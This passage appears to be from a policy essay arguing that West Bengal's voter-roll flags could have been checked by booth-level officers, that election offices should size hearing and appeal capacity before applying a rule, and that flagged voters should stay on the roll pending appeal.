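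West Bengal had enough staff to check every flag. The Commission told the court that it had 80,681 booth-level officers. Each would have had about 162 of the 13.1 million flags to check, which at five minutes per flag is 13 or 14 hours of work, or two working days. The officers could also have recognised Xalxo and Khalkho as the same name, the kind of knowledge that, according to The Wire, the software lacked. Because local staff may be careless or under political pressure, a second person could check a random sample of the flags each officer dropped and of those each officer kept, so that needless notices also count as errors.

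The office should also estimate its capacity before it applies a rule. If it can hold 100,000 hearings a day for 40 days, it can hear 4 million people, so if a rule would call 15 million to hearings, the office needs to narrow the rule or extend the deadline. It should do the same calculation for appeals. Tribunals that decide 960 cases a day can finish about 86,000 in three months, so the office isn't ready to delete anyone if deletions are likely to lead to 2 million appeals.

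The Commission has a legitimate interest in keeping ineligible people from voting, but neither an ineligible person's vote nor a wrongly removed person's missed vote can be corrected after the count. If half of the 2.2 million appeals are sound, keeping everyone on the roll while their appeals are pending would protect about 1.1 million eligible voters and temporarily leave about as many ineligible people on it. If 91% are sound, it would protect about ten eligible voters for every ineligible person left on the roll. Given these ratios, and because a misread digit can trigger a flag, the safer default is to leave people on the roll until someone has looked at the evidence and decided.
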